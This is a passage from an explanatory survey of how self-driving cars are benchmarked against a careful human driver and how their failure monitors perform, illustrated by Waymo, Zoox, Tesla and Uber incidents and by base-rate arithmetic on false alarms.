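The hard part is deciding when NIEON should react. A laboratory experimenter can time a reaction from the moment a light comes on, but in traffic there is often no such moment, because a car may drift for a second or two before anyone could tell that it was changing lanes. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an approach that starts timing at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Further evidence then accumulates until the driver responds.

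*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo quantifies this. The response time is a linear function of the ramp-up time, which is roughly the time between the first hint of a threat and unmistakable evidence of it. Researchers fitted the line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road. With invented values, if the response time were 0.4 seconds plus half the ramp-up time, the driver would respond after 0.5 seconds to a child who bursts into view in 0.2 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to a car that takes 2 seconds to drift across. The reactive driver in Regulation 157 does not respond faster to more urgent threats.

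Waymo runs its own system and NIEON through the same simulated conflicts and compares how many collisions each has and how many of those would injure someone. In these "responder-only" scenarios, another road user starts the conflict and the Waymo car has to respond. Waymo sets the pass mark for its own system and can make it stricter or more lenient, depending on the level of risk it considers acceptable. This is one of several tests the system must pass.

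### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign beside the school. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

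According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

Outsiders could not easily check the 14 mph figure. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, noted that Waymo had not released a video, and Waymo's statement does not give the response time or braking force of its modelled human. The figure is sensitive to both. By a rough calculation, if the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², a 14 mph impact implies that the human started braking only about a quarter of a second after the car. If the human had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been under 12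 mph.

The official investigations cover more than the braking. The NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March 2026, and in early September its case page still listed the probable cause as undetermined. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA plans to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools.

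### What a careful driver does before the conflict

NHTSA's question exposes a gap in Waymo's comparison. In the survey's terms, the comparison measures competence but leaves out most of what makes a driver careful. The modelled human takes over a car that is already doing 17 mph, so the comparison covers how well a human would respond to the girl, but not whether they would have already slowed down for the queue of cars outside a school.

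The omission matters a great deal at these speeds. We can assume that Waymo's 14 mph figure is right, and that its modelled human takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². We can then vary the starting speed while the same human sees the girl from the same distance.

| Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | About 8 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact |

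A human with ordinary reactions who drove 2 mph slower would have gained most of the benefit that Waymo claims for its software. At 12 mph, the human would have stopped with more than a metre to spare. The exact figures depend on the assumed one-second response time.

It is unclear whether a careful driver would have been going slower than 17 mph. That speed was well within the 25 mph limit at the crash site, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds before. The car had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Parents on the school run would know that children climb out of queueing cars, and many would drive past very slowly. Others would drive at 17 mph or faster, and nobody has published measurements of how drivers behave on that street at that hour.

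In Waymo's defence, Santa Monica police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, as Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported. That bears on her part in the collision, but children who cross in the wrong place are the reason drivers slow down near schools. A stronger defence is that Waymo uses NIEON only to test responses to conflicts that others start, and relies on other criteria for the rest of the drive. This is a fair defence of the test, but it doesn't support using the test's result as a verdict on the collision. Waymo came close to doing that when it presented the 14 mph figure as a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

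Engineers could start the simulation earlier, say when the car turned into the street, but they would then need a model of how fast a careful driver passes a school queue, which they cannot get from braking data. Mattas and colleagues make a similar point about motorways. Emergency systems such as automatic braking need only act at the last moment, but a car that does all the driving is also responsible for staying out of emergencies. Their model of an anticipating driver does this only for visible vehicles, so it would not slow down for a child still hidden behind an SUV. RSS has a rule for hidden road users, although the result depends on the speed it lets the car assume for them.

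The point where the comparison starts also affects what a car can learn about its own driving. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* suggests using its measures on board as well as in development, so a car could in principle compare its response with a reference driver's soon after a close call. If the comparison began when the girl appeared, the Santa Monica car would record a success, and it would record nothing on mornings when no child ran out.

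### The careful driver in law

Legislators have chosen the same standard, mostly without defining it mathematically. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring or controlling it. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles to guide that judgment. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

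The standard of a careful driver comes from traffic law. In Britain, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts have applied that test for years without a formula, because magistrates and jurors know roughly what good driving looks like. Engineers who have to test software before anyone has crashed can't rely on that kind of judgment. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulated tests for still concentrating on avoiding collisions and for not matching what regulators require for authorisation and monitoring. They propose a framework that would also score driving quality, both in single scenarios and overall, before and after vehicles go on the road.

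The UN has been working towards general rules for automated driving, beyond motorway lane keeping. Slides from a 2020 workshop held by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, quote an early draft with two requirements. Vehicles must not cause accidents that were "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and, in a passage still in brackets, they must perform at least as safely as a human driver. The same slide includes the question of how to assess this. In 2024, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted guidelines as a basis for a global regulation. Under these guidelines, part of the assessment happens after approval, when manufacturers are expected to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

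"At least as safe as a human" can describe a whole fleet or a single manoeuvre, and the two standards can conflict. A fleet might have half as many crashes as human drivers and still include a car that runs a red light and hits someone. Koopman and Widen want legal liability to depend on the manoeuvre. They propose that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. Under their proposal, a company couldn't escape liability by pointing to its fleet's statistics, just as a person who runs a red light can't escape it by pointing to twenty years without an accident.

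Their proposal would also make claims easier to bring. An injured person who sues over a defective product may have to find the flaw in the software and show that a better design existed, which requires expensive experts. Under a reasonable-driver test, the court only has to decide whether a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent, and doesn't need to know why the computer drove that way.

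A human standard can be too lenient for a machine that never tires and can see in every direction at once. In its annex, UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that it classifies as unpreventable for a human. If a company's duty is only to match what a reasonable person could do, it has no liability under that duty for failing to use sensors that see more than a person can. The human standard therefore works better as a minimum than as a definition of good driving.

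Koopman and Widen's test avoids the problem with Waymo's simulation because a court can consider how the car was driven before the child appeared. It can ask whether a reasonable driver who had just left a school entrance at drop-off time would have been driving 17 mph past a queue of cars. Reasonable people may disagree about the answer, and a monitor inside the car would need an answer before the child stepped out.

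## How a driving system monitors itself

Most existing monitors look for indirect signs of trouble in data the car already has, rather than judging, for example, whether 17 mph is too fast beside a school queue. In their survey of monitors for perception, Ferreira and colleagues sort them mainly by whether they use a neural network's inputs, internal values or outputs.

### Hardware and timing checks

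The simplest monitors check that the parts are working. They compare voltages, temperatures and message arrival times with fixed limits, and report a fault if a value is outside its limit. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, for example, should deliver one every 33 milliseconds. If nothing has arrived for 100 milliseconds, the car can switch to another camera or start a fallback. A frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture on time would pass this check, so engineers can add a counter that must go up with every new picture.

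Other checks examine the picture itself. Some learn a camera's normal noise and lighting and flag departures from them, and others look for water droplets. Kuhn's doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes a network by Jatzkowski and colleagues that recognises overexposed pictures with 97% accuracy. These checks are good at finding defective sensors and bad light, but they miss errors the perception system makes on sharp, well-lit pictures. Kuhn also points out that training a separate network for every expected defect would soon become too complex.

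A simple check can sometimes make up for a failure of perception. In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled software because a car that was stationary or barely moving could lose track of a person lying beside it and then drive off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox vehicles also have a separate system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff. An impact detector can register a bump without recognising a person, which could help in a case like the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, but it can't detect someone who collapses next to a parked car without touching it.

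### Confidence and disagreement

A neural network that classifies objects usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when that score is low. The score normally comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw number *z* for each class, and softmax divides exp(*z*) for that class by the sum of exp(*z*) over all classes. If the raw numbers are 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "lamp post", the confidence in "pedestrian" is about 94%.

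Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If an unfamiliar object produces −6, −9 and −10, which suggests a poor match with all three classes, the confidence in "pedestrian" is still 94%. Researchers have tried rescaling the raw numbers or replacing softmax with other formulas. Ferreira and colleagues find these corrections promising for flagging unfamiliar or corrupted images, but less effective at detecting actual mistakes. Also, a detector that misses a pedestrian altogether produces no confidence score for that pedestrian.

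Engineers can instead obtain several answers and measure how far they disagree. They can train several networks separately (an ensemble) or run one network repeatedly, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time (dropout). For example, the monitor raises no alarm if three runs of a steering network give 2°, 3° and 2°, but it does if they give −10°, 3° and 15°.

Kuhn reviews some encouraging results. Michelmore and colleagues used dropout to predict 73% of crashes in a driving simulator three seconds in advance, and an ensemble by Filos and colleagues detected 97.5% of planned paths that would have led to a crash. Fridman and colleagues compared Tesla's Autopilot with their own steering network and used disagreements between the two to predict when Autopilot would disengage, five seconds in advance and with 90% accuracy.

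Disagreement between networks is a poor guide to error when they all have the same gap in their training. If none of them has learned to recognise a child in a bulky winter coat, they may all report an empty pavement, and the monitor will detect no disagreement. Computing time is another limit. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for a moving vehicle, and that the available shortcuts are either still too slow or not reliable enough.

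### Novelty detection

Novelty detection measures how much an input differs from a network's training data. A common tool is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because it was trained only on familiar images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor compares the original with the copy and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

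Kuhn describes a radio-controlled car, built by Richter and Roy, that used an autoencoder in this way. The car detected every hallway it had not trained in and slowed down. After retraining on recordings from those hallways, it treated them as familiar and drove faster. The task was fairly easy because the new buildings often looked very different, down to the colour of the floor. On a real road, the only unfamiliar thing may be one small object. An autoencoder may also learn different features from the network it is meant to protect, even if both train on the same pictures.

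Other novelty monitors therefore use the values inside the driving network. They summarise those values as a list *z*, fit a probability distribution *p* to the lists produced by the training data, and use −log *p*(*z*) as the novelty score, so rarer internal states get higher scores.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested scores of this kind on two systems. LaneSegNet uses seven cameras to draw a map of nearby lanes, and VAD is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The researchers counted a LaneSegNet frame as a failure if the lanes it drew were off by more than half a metre on average. They counted a VAD path as a failure if it deviated from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or if it hit a road user whom the human had avoided.

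The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The novelty scores had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for LaneSegNet but only 0.50 and 0.53 for VAD. For VAD, a scene's novelty gave almost no indication of whether the plan would be bad, since the system can still fail on a familiar street.

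### Learned failure predictors

Engineers can also collect cases in which a driving system failed and train a second network to recognise situations that lead to failure. Roboticists call this introspection, although the second network often has no access to the driving system's internal workings.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool made what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal sets. On the first set, they trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from video. They then ran it on the second set, recorded where it deviated from the human, and trained the failure predictor on those deviations. They needed fresh recordings for this step because a network makes unrealistically few mistakes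 on its own training data. They tested both networks on the third set.

The failure predictor takes four video frames, along with recent speeds and steering angles, and classifies the next two seconds as safe or hazardous. "Hazardous" means that the driving network's speed or steering will differ from the human driver's by at least a set threshold at some point in those two seconds.

Hecker and colleagues then simulated handing the most hazardous scenes to a human driver. For comparison, they handed over the same share of the driving at regular intervals. When the human drove a quarter of the time, the predictor improved safety over this baseline by 19% if a failure meant a deviation of 5° or 2 km/h. With the same driving network, the improvement was 154% if a failure meant a deviation of 10° or 5 km/h. The researchers suspect that noise in the recordings had too much influence on what counted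 as a failure under the stricter definition. Their predictor also did better than a dropout monitor, they think because it was trained for this purpose.

Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich used a test driver's judgment instead of a comparison with a human's driving. They introduced the method in 2020 in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, and Kuhn's thesis develops it further. The researchers extracted 2,549 disengagements from six months of test drives around Munich. In each, the automated mode ended because either the test driver intervened or the car's own safety system handed back control. They took the ten seconds before each disengagement and added an equal number of ten-second clips of uninterrupted driving, for about 14 hours in total.

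One version of their monitor used only the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. It calculated a probability of failure from the last three seconds of these measurements and classified 78% of the test data correctly. A version that used camera images reached 85%, and one that combined the measurements, the images and the car's planned paths reached 89%. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), the team combined the images with the motion measurements and predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy, at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

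These figures come from a test in which half the clips ended in a disengagement. In ordinary traffic, where disengagements are rare, a false-alarm rate of 20% would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A seven-second warning may also be too short, since Kuhn notes that a person who is not watching the road can take up to half a minute to regain control.

Kuhn also examined the motion-based monitor's errors. Cars had tended to slow down in the last three seconds before a disengagement, and the monitor appeared to have learned to associate low speed with failure. The average speed in the failures it missed was more than 50% higher than in those it caught, and it often raised false alarms when a car was driving slowly. This is a weakness in a safety monitor, because a car going too fast for the street may still be driving smoothly.

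### How training labels define failure

Every training example is labeled as a failure or a success, and these labels serve as the predictor's reference model. If a failure is labeled as a success, the predictor learns to treat it as normal driving.

Hecker and colleagues used what one human driver did on one trip as the reference model. Their driving network failed most often at junctions, partly because it had no planned route and so no information about which way the human would turn. If the human turned left and the network would have gone straight on, the scene counted as a failure, even if both choices were perfectly safe. A scene counted as safe when the network copied a human who was driving too fast past a school.

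The VAD results suggest that a comparison with a human's driving can depend heavily on timing. Three seconds ahead, the planned position was more than a metre from the human's in the direction of travel in 79% of the frames tested, but more than a metre to the side in only 32%. Many of these deviations may mean only that the car would have driven a little faster or slower than the human.

A test driver's intervention is closer to what most people mean by failure, because someone in the car judged that it was no longer driving safely. Kuhn values these interventions because they capture failures that the car would have missed. They also cost nothing extra, because test drivers have to be in the car anyway. But if neither the driver nor the car detects a child standing behind a parked van, the clip can be labeled a success. When the car's own safety system ended the automated mode, the predictor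 learns to forecast that system's alarms, including its mistakes.

The Munich labels are also imprecise about time. All ten seconds before a disengagement count as failure, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, so the cause of the problem may not have come into view until near the end.

Engineers can check an object detector by comparing its output with pictures in which people have marked every vehicle and person. Some earlier monitors learned to flag pictures on which the detector's average accuracy fell below a threshold. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) points out that an average can hide individual misses. Suppose a picture contains eight vehicles and two pedestrians, and the detector misses only one pedestrian. It scores 100% for vehicles and about 50% for pedestrians, for an average of about 75%, so the picture would pass a threshold of 70%.

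Keser and Knoll instead label a picture as an error if the detector misses any marked object. This is stricter, but missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a child at the kerb. Reporting an object that isn't there does not count as an error.

### Monitors in 2026

Keser and Knoll's monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), reads the values inside an object detector. Detectors process a picture in layers, from early ones that pick up fine detail to later ones that respond to whole objects. Earlier monitors often read only the last layer. LFA averages the values in each of four layers, learns how much weight to give each layer, and estimates whether the detector has missed something.

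Keser and Knoll tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on two driving datasets. KITTI has 7,481 labelled urban images, while BDD100K has 100,000 images with more varied weather and light. They compared it with three baseline monitors, one that used the detector's confidence scores and two that used its last layer. Of the two last-layer monitors, the table includes only the simpler one. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of error images that the monitor missed.

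| Detector and images | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 (18%) | 0.89 (6%) | 0.91 (21%) |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 (31%) | 0.79 (20%) | 0.84 (20%) |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 (42%) | 0.77 (33%) | 0.80 (13%) |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 (17%) | 0.70 (4%) | 0.72 (3%) |

LFA had the highest AUROC in every row, though its lead on BDD100K was small. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few misses, because those depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the pictures with errors, while the last-layer monitor missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to an imbalance between pictures with and without errors. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA missed 3%, but its published scores imply that nearly a third of its alarms were false.

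Keser and Knoll blame some false alarms on incomplete labels and suggest that LFA may be picking up real gaps in perception. Their two examples don't support this very well. In one, the detector found unlabeled distant vehicles, and in the other, an unlabeled bicycle. Since the detector had found these objects, the examples give no reason to think the alarms were correct.

We also don't know how well LFA works on unfamiliar data. Keser and Knoll report good results on both KITTI and BDD100K, but they trained a separate monitor for each. The monitors for Faster R-CNN gave the most weight to the second layer on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, so a monitor trained on one might not work well on the other.

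Advani and colleagues questioned whether monitors need to read a network's internal values. They trained failure predictors on the internal values of LaneSegNet and VAD, and compared them with predictors that used only information available outside the network. On 4,439 LaneSegNet test frames, a predictor using the internal values reached an AUROC of 0.780. A predictor using only the finished lane map, including lane shapes and confidence scores, reached 0.825. Combining the two gave 0.811.

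For VAD, the outside information was the car's current motion, the navigation command and the planned path. The researchers used 5,119 test frames and repeated the comparison with several definitions of failure, four of which are in the table.

| Definition of failure | Internal values | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
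| Heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path touches the road boundary where the human's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

Adding the internal values did not produce a statistically clear improvement in any of these tests. The internal values contained information about failures, but the predictors could get it just as well from the car's motion and planned path.

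The high scores for heading were misleading. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a predictor given only the navigation command scored 0.795. When Advani and colleagues looked only at sharply curved paths, where most of the errors occur, every monitor did little better than chance. The monitors had mostly learned to tell turning from driving straight, much as the Munich monitor had learned to treat slow driving as a failure.

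The predictors did worst at identifying plans that would pass within a metre of someone, although passing that close is much nearer to physical danger than deviating from a human's path. Even the better results leave many failures undetected. Under the definition of failure that combined deviations with collisions, 31% of VAD's plans failed. When the outside-information monitor rejected the fifth of the plans it rated riskiest, 17% of the rest were still failures.

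Advani and colleagues studied only two systems and did not test the monitors in unfamiliar conditions. They used recorded drives, so VAD's plans never controlled a car. Their label for LaneSegNet measures errors only in lanes that the system drew close to real ones. A lane that the system missed completely does not count as an error, so the label does not train a predictor to warn about missed lanes.

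### Smoke, glare and fog

In two recent cases on American roads, vehicles did not detect how poorly they could see. In the first, on 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. The scene had no traffic cones until emergency responders put them out after the car reversed. Zoox identified no injuries.

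Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall report's sections on the cause and any possible warning are blank, so it is unclear what eventually made the car brake. According to the report, the new software "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, but Quartz (2026) quotes Zoox as describing the update as "adding the ability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. If the second description is accurate, the older software may have had no check for smoke in those situations.

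A hardware check could have passed every sensor, because smoke blocks a sensor's view without damaging it. A learned predictor would also have had little relevant training data, since Zoox described this as the only event of its kind in its experience. In a press release about the BMW work, the Technical University of Munich (2021) acknowledged that its monitor could recognise only situations it had encountered before. Novelty detection is more promising here, provided the smoke looks different enough from the training data before the car enters it.

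The second case involves much more ordinary conditions. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA estimated in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) that the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about relatively common causes of poor visibility. These include sun glare and fog, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A monitor that looks for novelty may not react to these conditions, because any large driving dataset probably contains many examples of low sun.

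According to Carscoops' *Feds Expand Tesla FSD Investigation After Visibility Failures*, Tesla developed a monitor called "degradation detection" after it switched to relying on cameras alone in mid-2021. The monitor is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, following a report of a fatal crash in November 2023.

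In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Its closing summary of the first stage lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) also found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitor meant to warn of its limits both failed in the same poor visibility.

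The update may not be enough, since it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, due by 12 August, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The requests cover a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall.

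## False alarms, suppressed alarms and requests for help

Engineers have to choose how high a monitor's score must be before the car acts on it. A lower threshold catches more failures, often earlier, but also causes more false alarms. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off in collision warnings for human drivers. An early warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because either the sensor is wrong or the hazard goes away. Drivers who get many unnecessary warnings stop trusting the system.

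### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose engineers divide about 278 hours of a fleet's driving into 100,000 ten-second windows, and 1 window in 1,000 comes just before a failure. Their monitor catches 85% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of the other windows. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* reports detection and false alarm rates close to these.

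The monitor catches 85 of the 100 failures, but it also raises 19,980 false alarms in the other 99,900 windows, more than one for every minute of driving. Only about 0.4% of its 20,065 warnings are correct.

In general, if a share *b* of windows precede a failure, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those and raises false alarms in a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of correct warnings is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Half the warnings are correct when *f* = *bc* / (1 − *b*), which here is 0.085%, or about 1 false alarm in every 1,175 ordinary windows. If failures were ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate would have to be about ten times lower to keep half the warnings correct. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised this problem for human drivers, who also rarely face an imminent crash, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

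Engineers can't solve the problem of false alarms just by raising the threshold, because the monitor then misses more failures. The table shows how the same monitor performs at different thresholds, assuming its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary windows and one for windows before a failure.

| False-alarm rate | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 99,900) | Warnings that are right |
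|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95 | 39,960 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 85 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 59 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 33 | 999 | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

If engineers adjusted this monitor so that half of its warnings were right, it would catch fewer than one failure in a hundred. They would need a much better monitor to get half of the warnings right and still catch 85 failures in a hundred.

Whether 0.4% is acceptable depends on what the car does with a warning. At that rate, it responds unnecessarily 235 times for each failure it catches. If it only slows slightly, 235 small delays may be worth accepting to prevent a serious crash. If it makes an emergency stop each time, it may cause more crashes than it prevents. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a drastic response.

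Real monitors can be less intrusive than the one in this example, at least on familiar roads. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a monitor that tries to anticipate bad decisions in encounters with other road users. In just under six minutes of clear-weather city driving without conflicts, the first version raised nine false alarms. A later version, which could abstain from judging, raised two, or about one every three minutes. On motorway recordings, which the monitor was not designed for, the first version raised 25.4 a minute and the later version 7.5. Two city alarms are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers warn that the city recordings were sampled less often, which made alarms harder to trigger.

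A correct warning protects people only if the car acts on it. The car has to detect a problem, judge how serious it is and respond adequately, and it can fail at any of these steps. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the car would deal properly with about 73% of problems.

### Tempe: a delayed response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. Those records show that the system reported no fault in itself or its sensors during that time.

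| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | By turns an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, either stationary or travelling along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's path | Registered an emergency and began a one-second delay |
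| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The system detected the woman early but took 4.4 seconds to register an emergency. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection.

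Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Its software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car covered about 19 metres in that second.

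When the delay ended, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The NTSB concluded that this design made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to brake. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

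By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because the car recognised the danger too late. It was about 22 metres from the woman when it registered the emergency. If it had started braking at once but kept to its 5 m/s³ limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

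Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory-fitted braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

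After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and let the software brake hard to make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't prove that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. Uber also fixed the poor tracking by having the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and made the software allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to avoid the woman.

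### San Antonio: slowing when the car should have stopped

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

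This car had a working check for the hazard, unlike the Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke in Las Vegas. It classed the water as possibly too deep to cross, but then chose the wrong response. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

The recall report gives no cause. One possible explanation is that engineers require stronger evidence before a car stops in a fast lane than on a quiet street, because stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. Slowing down is also a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, since it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. It is much less useful against a flood, because deep water can carry away a slow car too. For such a hazard, a car should stop even when the probability of danger is fairly low.

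On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where they were likely to flood. This narrows the operational design domain but does not change how a car responds to deep water, so it offers little protection if a road floods where the maps and forecasts show no particular risk. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May 2026, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

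### San Francisco: too many requests at once

A car that is uncertain can also ask a person for help. Waymo's cars contact remote assistants, who advise the car on the safest action but do not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 severely strained this arrangement.

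Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo adopted this precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller power cuts.

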